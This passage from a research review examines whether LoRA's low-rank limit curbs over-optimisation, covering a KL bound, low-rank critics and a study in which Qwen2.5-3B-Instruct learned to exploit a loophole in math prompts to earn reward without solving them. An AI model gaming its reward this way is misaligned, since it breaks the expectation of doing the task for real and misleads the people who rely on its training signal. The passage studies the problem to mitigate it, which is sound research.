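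Rottman and colleagues explain the effect of rank with a bound for a network with a single layer. If ΔA and ΔB are the changes in the two LoRA matrices since the start of training, the layer's output changes by approximately

(B₀ΔA + ΔB A₀)x

The total size of a matrix of rank r, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most √r times its largest singular value. Applying this to both terms, for an input with k entries, gives

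KL ≤ μeᵘ, with u = μ = √(rk) × (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. A higher rank therefore allows a larger divergence if everything else stays the same. But ‖ΔA‖ and ‖ΔB‖ can also grow, and the rank does not limit them. Their worst-case values in the paper increase exponentially with the number of training steps.

With those worst-case values, the rank affects the bound only through the factor (2√r + √d + √k)², where d is the number of outputs. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this factor is 17,424 at rank 4 and 22,689 at rank 128, an increase of 30%. So near the starting point, where the approximation holds, the bound grows much more slowly with rank than the measured divergence did. The bound also assumes that both LoRA matrices start with random values, whereas standard LoRA starts B at zero. Rottman and colleagues offer the analysis as qualitative intuition, and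 it includes no matching result showing that full fine-tuning must diverge further.

### Low-rank critics

A rank limit could also help by stopping a model from fitting errors in its training targets. Zhuang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on critics, which are networks that predict how much future reward an action will bring. A critic's training target is partly its own estimate:

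target = reward now + γ × estimated value of the next action

Here γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. Errors in the estimate feed back into the targets, which keep shifting during training.

In a simple test, the researchers trained a critic on 500 recorded random moves to estimate the value of always moving right along a row of 15 positions. Full training adjusted 82,176 parameters, while a rank-1 LoRA adjusted 1,088. Full training was the most accurate when the researchers supplied the true values as targets, but rank 1 was the most accurate when the targets came from the critic's own unreliable estimates, as premises 3 and 4 would suggest.

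On simulated robot-control tasks, LoRA critics gave the best or competitive results in most cases. They generally did better than sparse critics with a similar number of trainable parameters, so the benefit did not come from parameter count alone. Evidence that they overfitted less is mixed. Of two tasks where LoRA had the highest return, it had the lowest prediction error on held-out data in only one.

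These critics started from random weights, so the results may not carry over to pretrained language models. The errors also differ from those of a typical reward model. A low-rank limit may help a network avoid fitting errors that keep changing, but a consistent human preference for confident answers is a simple pattern that a small adapter can learn.

### Restricting updates to trusted directions

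In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both training reward and true performance while restricting updates. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn rewards without solving the problems. To find trustworthy directions, they first trained the model briefly on clean examples and extracted the strongest output directions of the resulting weight changes. They then projected every reinforcement-learning gradient onto one, five or ten of those directions.

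| Training method | Peak true reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the model exploited the loophole within about 50 steps. With five or ten trusted directions, it had not done so by step 200, and with one direction, it had not by step 400. A tight restriction can therefore delay over-optimisation considerably.

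Deng and colleagues restricted training to directions chosen using clean data, whereas LoRA learns its directions from the reward, including the loophole. Their study did not compare the chosen directions with random ones, which would show how much of the benefit came from having fewer directions and how much from having good ones.

### The experiment that would decide the matter

No published experiment appears to have tracked a preference-based reward and a separate measure of quality under both full fine-tuning and several LoRA ranks. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) used a second scorer to track models trained on one reward model's preferences, but only with rank-16 LoRA. Gernitis's per-step reward led to collapse at every rank and under full fine-tuning, but its flaw was so easy to exploit that it could have hidden smaller differences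 between the methods.

A decisive experiment could use the gold-model method to compare full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks such as 1, 8, 64 and 256, training the same policy against the same proxy each time. Researchers would tune the learning rate for each configuration, repeat every run with several seeds, and continue training well past the peak in the gold score. Each configuration would need runs with and without a divergence penalty. At regular intervals, the proxy and gold models would score answers to training prompts and to new ones, which would distinguish memorising the prompts from exploiting the proxy.

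The most informative experiment would compare the methods' gold scores at the same divergence from the original model. If the scores matched at every divergence, LoRA would only be slowing the policy's drift, and a developer could get the same protection from full fine-tuning by stopping earlier or using a stronger penalty. If low-rank policies scored higher, the restriction would be steering them away from the proxy's errors. Repeating the runs with proxies trained on different samples of comparisons would show whether that advantage was general or depended on the mistakes of one reward model.
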